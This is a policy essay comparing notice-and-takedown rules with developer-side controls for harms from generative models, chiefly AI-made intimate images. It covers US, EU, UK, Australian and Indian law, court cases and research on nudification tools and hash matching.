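# Notice-and-takedown or upstream controls: two ways to govern harms from generative models

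## Where a legal duty can fall between a model and its viewers

Generative models are programs that produce new images, video, sound or text after training on very large collections of existing material. Most of what people make with them is harmless, but some people use them to make fake nude pictures of classmates, near-copies of copyrighted works, or fake footage of a candidate before an election. Lawmakers have two main ways to respond. Notice-and-takedown requires a platform (a service that hosts or spreads what its users post) to remove a specific item once it receives a valid complaint about it. Upstream controls apply before the harmful item exists and fall mostly on the developer, who builds a model or generation tool and decides what it will produce.

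Much of the evidence on how notice-and-takedown compares with upstream controls comes from cases of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means nude or sexual pictures made or shared without the consent of the person shown. When the pictures are AI-generated, they are called synthetic NCII. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 1 in 17 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they had been victims of deepfake nudes.

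### From training data to audience

Suppose a student copies a classmate's photo from social media, uses software to turn it into a nude, and posts the result. This involves five steps: training data, model, application, posting and viewing. Different parties control these steps, and none sees all five.

A model learns what faces and bodies look like from its training data. The developer, or whoever assembled the dataset, chooses what goes in and can search it for illegal material. At this stage, nobody can know that a particular classmate will become a target. Removing abusive pictures also doesn't reliably remove the model's ability to make new ones. Kale and colleagues trained image models on pictures of blond people and separate pictures of people wearing glasses, and the models could then draw blond people in glasses, although the training data contained no examples of the combination.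 They worry that a model will combine children and adult pornography in the same way.

How a developer releases a model largely determines what it can control. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor and block requests. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and its developer can no longer monitor it after the download, as Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*. Other people then adapt the model, often with a LoRA, a small add-on file that can steer a general model towards one person's likeness after training on a few photos. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, followed discussions on 4chan and Reddit for 165 days and found 156 LoRAs aimed at 141 female celebrities, along with links to 54 commercial nudification tools, which turn ordinary photos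 into nudes. They also linked 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer became a creator to users who wrote guides and answered questions, and a duty on the original developer does not cover those users.

The application is the software where the student uploads the photo and types a request, either a nudification tool or a general chatbot. Its operator sees more than anyone else in the chain, including the source photo, the request, the output and usually an account, but cannot see whether the person pictured consented. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, reviewed 1,526 exchanges in which the chatbot Grok produced a sexualised image on request. Users wrote as if the picture showed themselves in 57 exchanges and someone else in the other 1,469. The researchers could not verify whether there was consent in either group. If the student instead runs an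 open-weight model on a home computer, there is no operator.

When someone posts a picture, the platform receives a finished file. It has no record of the prompt, and people who share such pictures rarely say how they made them. The platform has to work out whether the picture shows a real, identifiable person who did not agree to it. A complaint from that person provides most of the answer. This is the best practical argument for notice-based rules, because the person in the picture knows something that nobody upstream can find out.

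A person has to know about a picture of herself before she can report it. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 24,105 synthetic items for *From Celebrities to Anyone* from a 4chan board where users request sexual images of people they name or show. Of these items, 55.8% targeted non-celebrities. Those items rarely left the thread where they first appeared, so the person shown may never hear of them. One interviewee told STV News, in *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, that survivors with post-traumatic stress are "expected to find images of themselves".

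Real cases have more parties than this. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps 11 categories of technology behind synthetic NCII, including search engines, app stores, cloud hosts and payment processors. Any of these can cut off a tool without seeing a picture. But of the 63 US state laws that Ding and colleagues read, five explicitly target technology actors, while the vast majority target the individuals who make, solicit or spread the images. The chain can also be shorter than five steps, as with Grok on X, where generating the image and publishing it are the same act.

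### Who acts, and when

Arguments about these rules tend to merge two separate choices: whether the duty falls on the platform or the developer, and whether it applies before or after the harm.

| | After harm, on a complaint | Before harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Platform** | Removes a reported picture | Checks every upload against a list of known pictures and blocks matches |
| **Developer** | Takes a report about an output, then changes the filter or closes the account | Filters training data, refuses certain requests, screens outputs |

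Notice-and-takedown and upstream controls are in opposite corners of this table because they differ in both who acts and when. If upstream controls do better somewhere, the reason could be that developers are better placed to act, or that acting early is better whoever does it. The other two cells help to separate these explanations, and there are real examples of both. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, told platforms to have automated matching of intimate images in place by 30 September 2026 or to prove that they curb the images equally well by other means. On the developer's side, Kale and colleagues report that some providers let users flag harmful outputs, prompts and models. A developer that receives such a report cannot recall a picture that is already circulating, but it can make the next request fail, provided the model still runs on its own servers.

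A platform that blocks known pictures can stop a new upload before it appears, but only because somebody found and reported an earlier copy. Under notice-and-staydown rules, for example, a platform must remove the reported item and keep the same content from being uploaded again.

Sites that host models for download are harder to classify. They are platforms that can receive complaints, but the complaint is about a generator. Mai and colleagues describe a person who suspects that a hosted model exists to make nude images of her. The most straightforward check is to run the model and compare its output with her photo, which risks creating new intimate images of her. No established procedure avoids this risk.

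### Speed, overreach and coverage

Three yardsticks make the approaches comparable.

Speed means both the time from the first appearance of harmful content to its removal or prevention and the share of views this avoids. If V(t) is the number of views a picture has collected t hours after posting, and V(∞) is the total it would have collected without intervention, then removal after T hours avoids a share of 1 − V(T)/V(∞). For example, if a picture would have drawn 10,000 views, 9,000 of them in the first two days, removing it at 48 hours avoids a tenth of the total. Researchers can get T from timestamps, but they have to estimate V(∞) from similar items that stayed up.

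T includes the time it takes the victim to discover the picture, the time she takes to file a complaint, and the time the platform takes to handle it. The 48-hour limit in the US TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only the handling. The UK duty is broader on paper, since Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* refers to systems that minimise how long illegal content is present. The effect of an upstream control on T is close to all or nothing, because the control either prevents the picture from appearing, which makes the avoided share 100%, or fails and saves no time.

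Overreach happens when lawful content is removed or a model refuses a lawful request. Measuring it requires people to check a sample of decisions. The error rate depends heavily on the denominator, so a company and a critic could quote very different figures for the same system. The Grok study gives an example, although its automated detector was used only for research and removed nothing. The detector flagged 2,643 of 50,041 conversations as synthetic NCII, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526. About 42% of the flags were therefore wrong, but the wrong flags affected only about 2% of the conversations without such imagery.

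Preventing wrongful removals can also slow takedowns. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) recommends more human checking where a platform tunes its matching to catch as much as possible, because uploaders can lose access or income over false matches. It accepts less checking where the technology is reliable and review would delay a takedown.

Coverage is the share of harmful output that passes through someone the rule binds. Measuring it requires tracing items to their source, which Cui and colleagues did on one forum with a commercial detector that estimates which model made a picture. The Stable Diffusion family accounted for 42.4% of the images they traced and a model called Wan for 66.5% of the videos, and both are open-weight. A duty to monitor requests would have caught little on that forum, because nobody was in a position to monitor them. The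 attributions are only software estimates, and they leave out pictures in which only the clothing was fake, which the detector often misclassifies as real photos. A coverage figure also means little without knowing where the sample came from. The Grok researchers sampled X in overlapping weeks, and by design every item in their sample came from one company's closed system.

### Hash matching and the next picture

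Platforms that filter uploads for known material mostly rely on hash matching. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. The platform computes the hash of each upload and checks it against a database of hashes of forbidden files, so it can find copies without keeping the forbidden files themselves.

*Outside Looking In* (2022), a paper on content moderation in encrypted services, describes two families of hash. A cryptographic hash changes completely if the file changes at all, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash depends on how the picture looks, so similar pictures get similar hashes. The platform sets how much difference it will tolerate, and a looser setting catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures.

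StopNCII.org, a service run by the British charity SWGfL, follows this sequence. A person selects an image on her own device, which computes the hash, and only the hash is sent to a shared bank. Partner platforms compare it with uploads and review any match. According to StopNCII.org's *FAQ*, she must be the person shown, have been an adult in the picture, and have access to it. Synthetic images qualify. The service does not cover encrypted messages or non-partner sites.

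It is less clear how much editing the method can tolerate. *CaseLinker* (2026), a paper on analysing reports of crimes against children, says the perceptual hash PhotoDNA recognises images after resizing, cropping or colour changes. StopNCII, which uses PhotoDNA and a similar system to match photos, warns that cropping or adding a filter may prevent a match. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) describes deliberate attacks on such hashes, either to disguise a forbidden picture or to make a different picture match it. For video, StopNCII uses MD5, a cryptographic hash, so trimming a clip by a second prevents a match. About a third of the items in the 4chan study were videos.

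Generators cause a deeper problem than editing does. An image model typically starts from random noise, so the same photo and the same request can yield a different picture every time, with another pose or background. Each picture is a new file that was never in any database, and even a perfect perceptual hash would not help because the picture is not a copy of an earlier one. The victim can have the first image removed everywhere, and the student can make another in a minute. Cui and colleagues cite services that charge as little as six cents an image. Staydown rules have the same weakness because they also depend on recognising the same content.

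Hash matching is still effective against a single picture that thousands of people repost. It helps least when someone makes a picture once for a small audience, as seems to be the case for most of the non-celebrity material on that 4chan board. Machine-learning classifiers can flag pictures that no database contains, but identity and consent are harder to detect than nudity. Mai and colleagues note that no guidance specifies how closely a generated face must resemble someone before that person counts as identifiable. Hash matching does not solve the problem upstream either. Some sites keep lists of hashes for banned models, but Kale and colleagues point out that a cryptographic hash stops matching after a minor change to the model.

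### Harm without an audience

Some harms depend on distribution. A false accusation damages a reputation only if other people read it, and a fake video of a candidate cannot mislead voters who never see it. In these cases, removing the content quickly can prevent most of the damage, and the share of views avoided is a fair measure of success.

Other harms begin when the picture is made. Ding and colleagues include creating or sharing an intimate image without consent, and threatening to do either, in their definition of the abuse. England and Wales punish the creation of such images of adults, while US federal law punishes only their distribution. Synthetic child sexual abuse material also causes a harm that does not depend on how many people view it. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes investigators using scarce forensic resources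 on synthetic pictures while the abuse of real children goes undetected.

Notice-based rules are weakest against blackmail, because the threat works while the picture is still private, when there is no post to report and no viewing to prevent. In a survey that Kale and colleagues cite, 13% of US victims of sexual extortion said the perpetrator had used AI to make the material. If the blackmailer sends the victim the picture as proof, she has the file, and StopNCII advises people in her position to hash it immediately. Hashing can keep the picture off partner platforms, but it does not stop the blackmailer from sending it to her family in an encrypted message.

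## What notice-based laws require of platforms

Notice-and-takedown began as a copyright rule. The US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998, when copyright holders feared mass copying online and technology companies feared lawsuits over what their users copied. The procedure, set out in Section 512 of the US copyright statute, is optional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). A platform that follows it gets a safe harbour, so copyright owners cannot collect damages from it over what users post. Without the safe harbour, a platform can be sued for damages, though a court may still find it not liable.

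### The copyright procedure, step by step

Suppose a photographer finds one of her pictures on a site where users post images.

1. She sends a notice to the agent the platform has registered for complaints. She signs it, gives her contact details, names her picture and says where the copy is. She also states a good-faith belief that neither she nor the law has authorised the use.
2. The platform removes the copy "expeditiously". The statute gives no number of hours.
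3. The platform promptly tells the uploader, who can send a counter-notice. In it the uploader swears, under penalty of perjury, to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The uploader must also give a name and address and accept the authority of a federal court.
4. The platform forwards the counter-notice to the photographer. It restores the picture 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless she tells it that she has sued.
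5. Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice owes damages, including legal fees, to the people it harms.

The procedure lets both sides respond, but it favors the person who complains. The photographer's picture can come down the same day, while an uploader who is in the right waits at least two weeks to have it restored. That delay hardly matters for a holiday photo, but it can make a parody of this week's news out of date. The uploader must also swear to a belief that the removal was a mistake, whereas the photographer swears only that she may act for the copyright owner. In *Lenz v. Universal*, a dispute over a home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, a federal appeals court held that senders must consider fair use before they complain. It also held that an honest belief is enough even if it is unreasonable, which makes the penalty for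 false notices hard to enforce.

Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the safe harbour also requires a platform to have a policy for closing repeat infringers' accounts and to act when it learns of specific infringing items other than through a notice. The platform does not have to search for such items.

Section 512 works well for AI-made pictures once someone has posted them, since a near-copy of a cartoon character is a file at an address like any other. It is poorly suited to the model itself, because the hosting safe harbour covers material that a platform stores at a user's direction, and the sender of a notice has to say where that material is. The sender can't give a location for a model's ability to draw the character again.

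### Cox v. Sony and the reason to act on notices

The value of a safe harbour depends on how much liability it removes, so a case about an internet access company matters to every site that receives takedown notices.

In 2013 and 2014, record labels sent Cox Communications more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who shared music files. Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with polite requests. According to Ochoa, it cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement over the two years and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The songs were on customers' computers, so Cox had no files to take down, but an appeals court still ruled that it had lost the safe harbour because its policy was too lax. A jury then awarded the labels $1 billion for infringement of 10,017 works.

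The Supreme Court heard the case in December 2025 and ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026. All nine justices agreed on the result. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a company is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing either that the company actively encouraged infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use. Continuing to provide the service despite knowing about the infringement is not enough. For about fifty years, lower courts had treated knowledge plus a material contribution as sufficient.

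Sony argued that this would leave the safe harbours with no purpose. The majority replied that the DMCA only creates defences and does not itself make anyone liable. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with Sony about the consequences, though she would also have ruled for Cox on narrower grounds. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes her warning that access providers no longer face a realistic prospect of liability "regardless of whether they take steps to address infringement on their networks".

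Lawyers disagree about how far Cox reaches. Corwin (2026), in *No Safe Harbor*, calls the damage to the DMCA irretrievable. Ochoa expects hosting platforms to keep acting on notices, because Cox dealt with only one of the three grounds on which they can be held liable. A host can also be liable directly, for its own infringement, or vicariously, for profiting from infringement that it could control. Neither kind of liability requires intent, and the safe harbour protects against both.

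Ochoa's argument is the better one for hosts, though the threat of direct liability is reduced because many courts first look for a deliberate act by the host. Statutory damages restore some of that threat, since they run from $750 to $150,000 per work. A host with a 1% chance of losing a case over 10,000 works faces an expected cost between $75,000 and $15 million, and a takedown desk may well be cheaper.

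Early rulings give platforms another reason for caution. A photographer alleged that Twitter, now X, had ignored more than 100 of his company's takedown notices, and six days after the Cox decision a California court let the case go ahead. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) explains that the court distinguished Cox in a footnote, because Cox had at least discouraged its users from infringing while Twitter had allegedly done nothing. Courts assume the allegations are true at that stage, so the ruling is weak authority. In Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, the copyright lawyer Suzanne Hengl says the Cox decision is no "get-out-of-jail-free card" for platforms that ignore notices.

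Music publishers sued X in 2023 over songs in users' posts. In June 2026 the company asked a Tennessee court to dismiss the case, arguing that Cox rules out the publishers' theory (X Corp., 2026). The American record industry's trade body argues that Cox is about internet access companies (Complete Music Update, 2026). If X's reading prevails, a social network could leave a song up after reading a valid notice and not be liable for contributing to the infringement.

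Developers have adopted the same argument. Like an internet connection, a general image model has many lawful uses, and the Congressional Research Service expects Cox to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' infringement. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, has cited Cox to try to narrow a suit by Hollywood studios. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' response that Cox leaves room for claims that a company deliberately promoted infringement. Tools with a narrow purpose are more likely to create liability. In May 2026 a California court refused to dismiss a claim that the chipmaker NVIDIA gave customers scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the authors who sued challenged only those scripts, not the rest of NVIDIA's general-purpose toolkit.

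### Section 230: no duty to answer a complaint

For most other harms, American platforms have no general duty to respond to notices. Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

*Zeran v. America Online* shows what this means for defamation. In 1995 an anonymous user posted fake adverts for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received many abusive calls and complained to AOL repeatedly. A federal appeals court held in 1997 that his complaints did not make AOL liable for the posts. The court reasoned that if notice created liability, AOL would have to investigate every complaint quickly or delete the post. Because deleting is easier, anyone who disliked a post could then get it removed by complaining.

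Section 230's exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property, and the intellectual property exception allows Section 512 to exist alongside it. A victim of intimate image abuse can therefore send a DMCA notice if she took the original nude photo herself, because she owns the copyright, but she usually can't if her boyfriend took it. Courts also disagree about whether the intellectual property exception includes state laws that protect a person's likeness, so a deepfake victim's chances against a platform can depend on where she sues. The federal appeals court for California says the exception covers only federal intellectual property, while the one for Pennsylvania has allowed a likeness claim against Facebook.

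Whether Section 230 protects a model's own output is unsettled, although the wording suggests it does not. The statute protects against liability for information from "another" content provider, and it defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company whose model draws a picture seems at least partly responsible for creating it. The argument for protection is that the user supplies the idea, the training data supplies the material, and the model is a neutral tool. This is more persuasive for a chatbot that repeats a passage from a web page than for an image generator that produces a new picture. Justice Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 hearing that generated content would not be protected, but his remark is not binding. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, an early American libel suit over a chatbot's output, a Georgia court ruled for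 OpenAI in 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds, which left the Section 230 question open.

### The European Union: notice, reasons and appeal

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers all illegal content, including pirated films, defamation and intimate images. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for what users store as long as it does not know that the content is illegal and acts expeditiously once it finds out. Article 16 requires every host to offer an easy electronic way to report content. Anyone reporting an item must explain why it is illegal and give its exact location.

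A complaint amounts to knowledge only if a careful host could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. This test is a sensible filter for hard cases. A woman's report that a nude picture of her is fake and that she never agreed to it will usually meet it. A politician's complaint that a satirical video is defamatory may not, and the host can then leave the video up while someone works out whether it is illegal.

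Uploaders have more protection than in the United States. The host must give reasons for a removal and run an internal appeal system, which most uploaders can use for six months. Uploaders can also take the dispute to an independent body. Small companies are exempt from some of these duties. Hosts must also suspend people who frequently send plainly unfounded notices. Regulators can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules.

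Article 8 forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor what users post. This limits notice-and-staydown rules but doesn't rule them out. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts could order Facebook to remove identical copies of a post that defamed the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek. They could also order it to remove equivalent posts if it could find them without judging each one afresh.

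The same court went much further in December 2025, using data-protection law. An anonymous user of a Romanian classified-ads site owned by Russmedia had posted an advert falsely claiming that a woman offered sexual services, with her photos and phone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, faster than any notice law discussed here requires when a victim complains, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that the operator had to identify adverts containing sensitive personal data before publication and check that the advertiser was the person shown, and that it could not use the hosting exemption to avoid these duties. The ruling requires a marketplace to act before harm occurs, but it is still unclear how much of it applies to social networks, where users post far more and do so without placing an order for an advert.

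### The Take It Down Act

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. The Act made publishing non-consensual intimate images a federal crime immediately and gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to build a removal process. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal requirement. The person in the picture cannot sue the platform under the Act.

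The Act treats real and fake pictures alike. The FTC (2026) told businesses that the Act covers "digital forgeries", including images made with AI, and that it applies to social media, messaging services, and apps and sites for sharing images or video. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) lists four requirements for a valid request: a signature, enough information to find the picture, a brief statement of good-faith belief that the picture is non-consensual, and contact details. The person shown, or someone they authorise, can send the request.

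The platform must then remove the picture as soon as possible and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. Orrick notes that nobody yet knows what counts as reasonable. "Identical" is also narrow, since a cropped copy is arguably a different picture. The Act requires a little more than plain notice-and-takedown, but it falls well short of staydown because it has no express duty to block later uploads.

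| | US copyright (Section 512) | EU Digital Services Act | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | "Expeditiously" | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours |
| Copies | Those the notice locates | Those the notice locates, unless an order goes further | Known identical copies too |
| Uploader's remedy | Counter-notice, then restoration | Reasons, internal appeal, outside body | None in the Act |
| False complaints | Damages for knowing misrepresentation | Suspension of frequent abusers | No specific penalty |
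| Price of ignoring a valid complaint | Loss of the safe harbour | Loss of the liability exemption, possible fines | Up to $53,088 per violation |

The FTC began enforcement in the week before the deadline, when its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X. On 19 May the FTC (2026) opened a website where people can report platforms that miss the deadline or offer no way to make a request. A day later, it announced warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools (FTC, 2026).

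Those 12 letters apply a notice law to services that make the pictures, and it fits them awkwardly. The FTC complained that the services appeared to have no process for removal requests, so its template letter has to treat a nudification service as a "covered platform". The Act defines that term broadly, as the National Law Review notes. It mainly covers sites that primarily provide a forum for user-generated content and sites that regularly publish or host non-consensual intimate images. A service that keeps a public gallery easily fits this definition. One that gives the picture to its customer and keeps no copy may not, and it would have nothing to remove either. A nudification company could add a request form, answer every request within 48 hours, and meet this part of the Act while continuing to make fake nude images of people's classmates.

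The May announcements mention no lawsuit or fine against a platform. In September the FTC was still gathering evidence from the public, and its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked people to report any platform that had not acted after 48 hours. Criminal enforcement has moved faster. In the first sentencing under the Act, a court gave James Strahler 15 years in prison for crimes that involved real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence, according to Cole's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026). The Justice Department also seized whole websites in June, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Seizing a site removes thousands of pictures without requiring victims to find their own, but it works only on sites devoted to the abuse,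 not on general platforms such as Reddit.

### Is 48 hours without a counter-notice fair?

Supporters of the Act usually begin with the case of Elliston Berry, a Texas girl who was 14 when a classmate used AI to make nude pictures of her and other girls and spread them on Snapchat. Her family spent about nine months trying to get the pictures taken down, and succeeded only after the office of Senator Ted Cruz, who sponsored the Act, contacted the company. Berry could not use the established legal process for copyright complaints because she held no copyright in the fakes, and Section 230 protected the platform if it did nothing. Many large platforms already removed such pictures under their own rules, but Berry's case showed that a victim could do little when one of them was slow.

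Critics mostly accept that and object to the procedure. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued before the Act passed that 48 hours is too short for a small platform to check a claim, so platforms will remove content before checking it or rely on automated filters. It also argued that the removal section covers a wider range of sexual content than the criminal section. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties organisation, warned about bad-faith requests and about pressure on encrypted messaging services, which cannot see the pictures they would have to remove. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which has campaigned against intimate image abuse for more than a decade, opposed the removal process while backing criminal penalties, in part because someone could use the process against lawful material such as a news photo of a topless protest.

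The Act's incentives support the critics' argument. A platform that removes a picture in good faith is protected from liability, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. Suppose a moderator thinks a request has a 5% chance of being valid. If the FTC pursued every violation for the full amount, refusing the request would cost an average of about $2,650, and removing the picture would cost nothing. The FTC will pursue very few violations, but companies don't know which ones.

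A copyright-style counter-notice would be a poor remedy. Under Section 512, the uploader's objection puts the material back unless the complainant goes to court within about two weeks. The same rule here would force a teenager to sue her classmate or see the picture restored. A European-style appeal is a better fit, because the picture stays down while a person at the platform reviews the objection. The Act doesn't stop platforms from offering one, and Orrick advises them to tell both the requester and the poster what they decided. A penalty for knowingly false requests would also help, with little burden on honest victims.

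### Shorter deadlines elsewhere

Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to take illegal content down swiftly once they know about it. In February 2026 the government announced that it would add a 48-hour limit for intimate images through its Crime and Policing Bill, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Ministers said a victim should have to report a picture only once. A time limit alone can't achieve this, because it applies to each platform separately. Ofcom's hash-matching measures are more important than the time limit because they can block a known picture on sites the victim has never heard of.

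In Australia, a victim can complain to the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, who can order the platform to remove an intimate image within 24 hours. An official reviews the image before the 24 hours begin, which lowers the risk of wrongful removals but lengthens the process.

India has gone furthest in shortening deadlines. Rules in force since 20 February 2026 give platforms two hours to act on a complaint about nudity or an intimate image, including a fake one, down from 24. Platforms have three hours to obey a removal order from a court or the government, down from 36.

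A shorter time limit prevents more views, but with diminishing returns, because the clock starts only when someone complains. If a victim takes nine days to discover a picture and the platform removes it in two hours instead of 48, the picture has been up for about nine days instead of eleven. Shorter limits also lead to more mistakes, especially when the decision is difficult. A trained reviewer can check a nude picture and a signed statement in two hours, if one is on duty. But three hours is very little time to decide whether a government order against a political video is lawful, and a platform that wrongly refuses the order risks losing its own legal protection.

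### Election deepfakes: the courts on overreach

California tried to extend notice-and-takedown to election content with AB 2655, a 2024 law that required large platforms to remove or label "materially deceptive" content around an election and to act on a report within 72 hours. A companion law, AB 2839, targeted people who distribute such content. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both after an AI-voiced parody advert for Kamala Harris spread on X. The advert's maker, Christopher Kohls, sued, and X joined the challenge to AB 2655.

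Judge John Mendez of the federal trial court ruled against both laws in August 2025. He found that Section 230 overrides AB 2655, because a state may not hold platforms responsible for their users' posts, and he struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment. When he first blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024, he pointed out that the label it required on parodies would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video, which is a fairly clear case of overreach.

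Minnesota's law has no notice step. It criminalizes sharing a deepfake in the run-up to an election if the person knows it is fake, or recklessly ignores the possibility, and intends to hurt a candidate or influence the result. X sued in April 2025, arguing that the law violates free speech, is too vague to follow, and conflicts with Section 230. X says a platform can't tell which posts would expose it to prosecution, so the safe course is to delete anything doubtful. A notice rule would partly address this, since the platform would know which posts were in dispute. But the notices would come largely from candidates, who have an incentive to describe effective attacks as deceptive.

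A victim's report is more reliable for intimate images than for election videos, because a woman who reports a fake nude knows that she never consented. A candidate who reports a video may know that the words are fake, but whether viewers will take it as a joke is a judgment that the candidate can't be trusted to make impartially.

The California rulings threaten the Take It Down Act less than they might seem to. Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, but the Act is a later federal law that expressly requires platforms to remove images. On free speech, the highest courts of Illinois, Vermont and Minnesota have upheld criminal laws against sharing intimate images without consent, mainly because those laws protect privacy. They punish someone only after a court has found that there was no consent, whereas the Act requires removal on one person's signed statement, without any such finding.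 A free speech challenge would probably focus on that difference.

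## What laws aimed at developers require

On 2 December 2026, the European Union began to ban AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban puts the main duty on the developer, which applies before any image is made, and nudification companies may no longer offer their tools in the EU. Such a company can meet the removal rules of the US Take It Down Act by adding a request form.

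### The EU ban on nudification systems

The ban is an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, whose Article 5 lists the practices the EU prohibits. Before the ban, EU law treated nudification mainly as a matter of harmful content, privacy and transparency, and no single law prohibited it, according to Euronews (2026). Members of the European Parliament pushed for a ban, and the scandal over Grok early in 2026 brought the issue wide attention. Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The same vote also postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, so the count doesn't measure support for the ban alone.

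The legal text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), prohibits:

1. offering a system in the EU if its intended purpose is to make such material;
2. offering a system for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards;
3. using any system for the purpose of making such material.

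The same conditions apply to a parallel ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

A nudification site falls under the first rule and a general chatbot with weak filters under the second. The third applies to "deployers", a term the AI Act defines to exclude personal, non-professional use. An advertising agency that uses an image generator to make a fake nude of an actress breaks the ban, but a student who makes one of a classmate at home probably doesn't. The student's case is left to criminal law. An EU directive requires member states to criminalise making and then publishing such fakes by June 2027, but lets each country decide whether making one and keeping it is a crime.

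The ban covers pictures, video and audio that realistically depict exposed intimate parts or explicit sexual activity. It doesn't cover cartoons, or a fake picture of a real woman in a bikini, even if she finds it humiliating. It also doesn't cover software that brightens a leaked nude photo or changes its background, because these edits don't expose more of the body.

A company may still sell a tool that makes nude images of people who consent. Consent must be explicit and specific to the image, and according to the regulation's recitals (the explanatory passages before the binding articles), the company should have reliable ways to collect and prove it. A checkbox that the uploader ticks for someone else is unlikely to count.

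### How "reasonable" safeguards create a duty of care

A capable image generator can draw nude bodies and can copy a face from a photo, so it can usually combine the two unless something stops it. A ban on every system with that ability would cover most image generators on the market. The second rule avoids this by making the developer liable only for bad outputs that reasonable precautions would have prevented. Lawyers call such a rule a duty of care.

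A regulator would first have to show that ordinary users can get such images repeatedly. One output after thousands of attempts probably wouldn't be "reproducible", but a reworded prompt that works reliably would be. The regulator would then examine the safeguards. The recitals' examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abusive accounts. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The standard rises as the industry improves, so a filter that passes in 2026 may fail in 2028.

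This duty also requires the developer to correct misuse that it observes or that others report, and the recitals list notice-and-action mechanisms among the possible safeguards. If a victim reports that a certain phrase gets past the filter and the company does nothing, it may be breaking the ban even though its filter was good enough at launch. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also has developers accept copyright complaints.

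Official guidance on the new bans is not yet final. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover them. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and will take comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. For now, developers can rely only on the recitals and legal advice. In *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the law firm Paul, Weiss advises developers of image, video and audio models to prioritize filtering training data and using classifiers on inputs and outputs.

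### Narrower laws on tools in Britain and the United States

Britain first targeted the people who make the images. Bailie (2026) explains in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence in England and Wales to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. The offence covers a student making such images at home, whom the EU ban leaves out, but police can act only once they learn that the image exists.

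Lawmakers then made it an offence to make or supply nudification tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on the new offences. Ministers had promised a law against tools designed for that purpose. This is narrower than the EU ban and probably excludes a general chatbot with poor filters. The narrower scope makes it easier for a supplier to tell whether the offence applies. Prosecutors don't need to find a victim, but they need a defendant within reach of a British court, and many nudification services operate from abroad.

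Testing the safeguards that a law requires can itself be illegal. In Britain, making a sexual image of a child is a crime, with few exceptions, even if the maker only wants to know whether a model will refuse. A developer could therefore commit this offence by testing its own filter. In November 2025 the government proposed using its Crime and Policing Bill to let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run such tests. The protection would cover only testers whom ministers had named.

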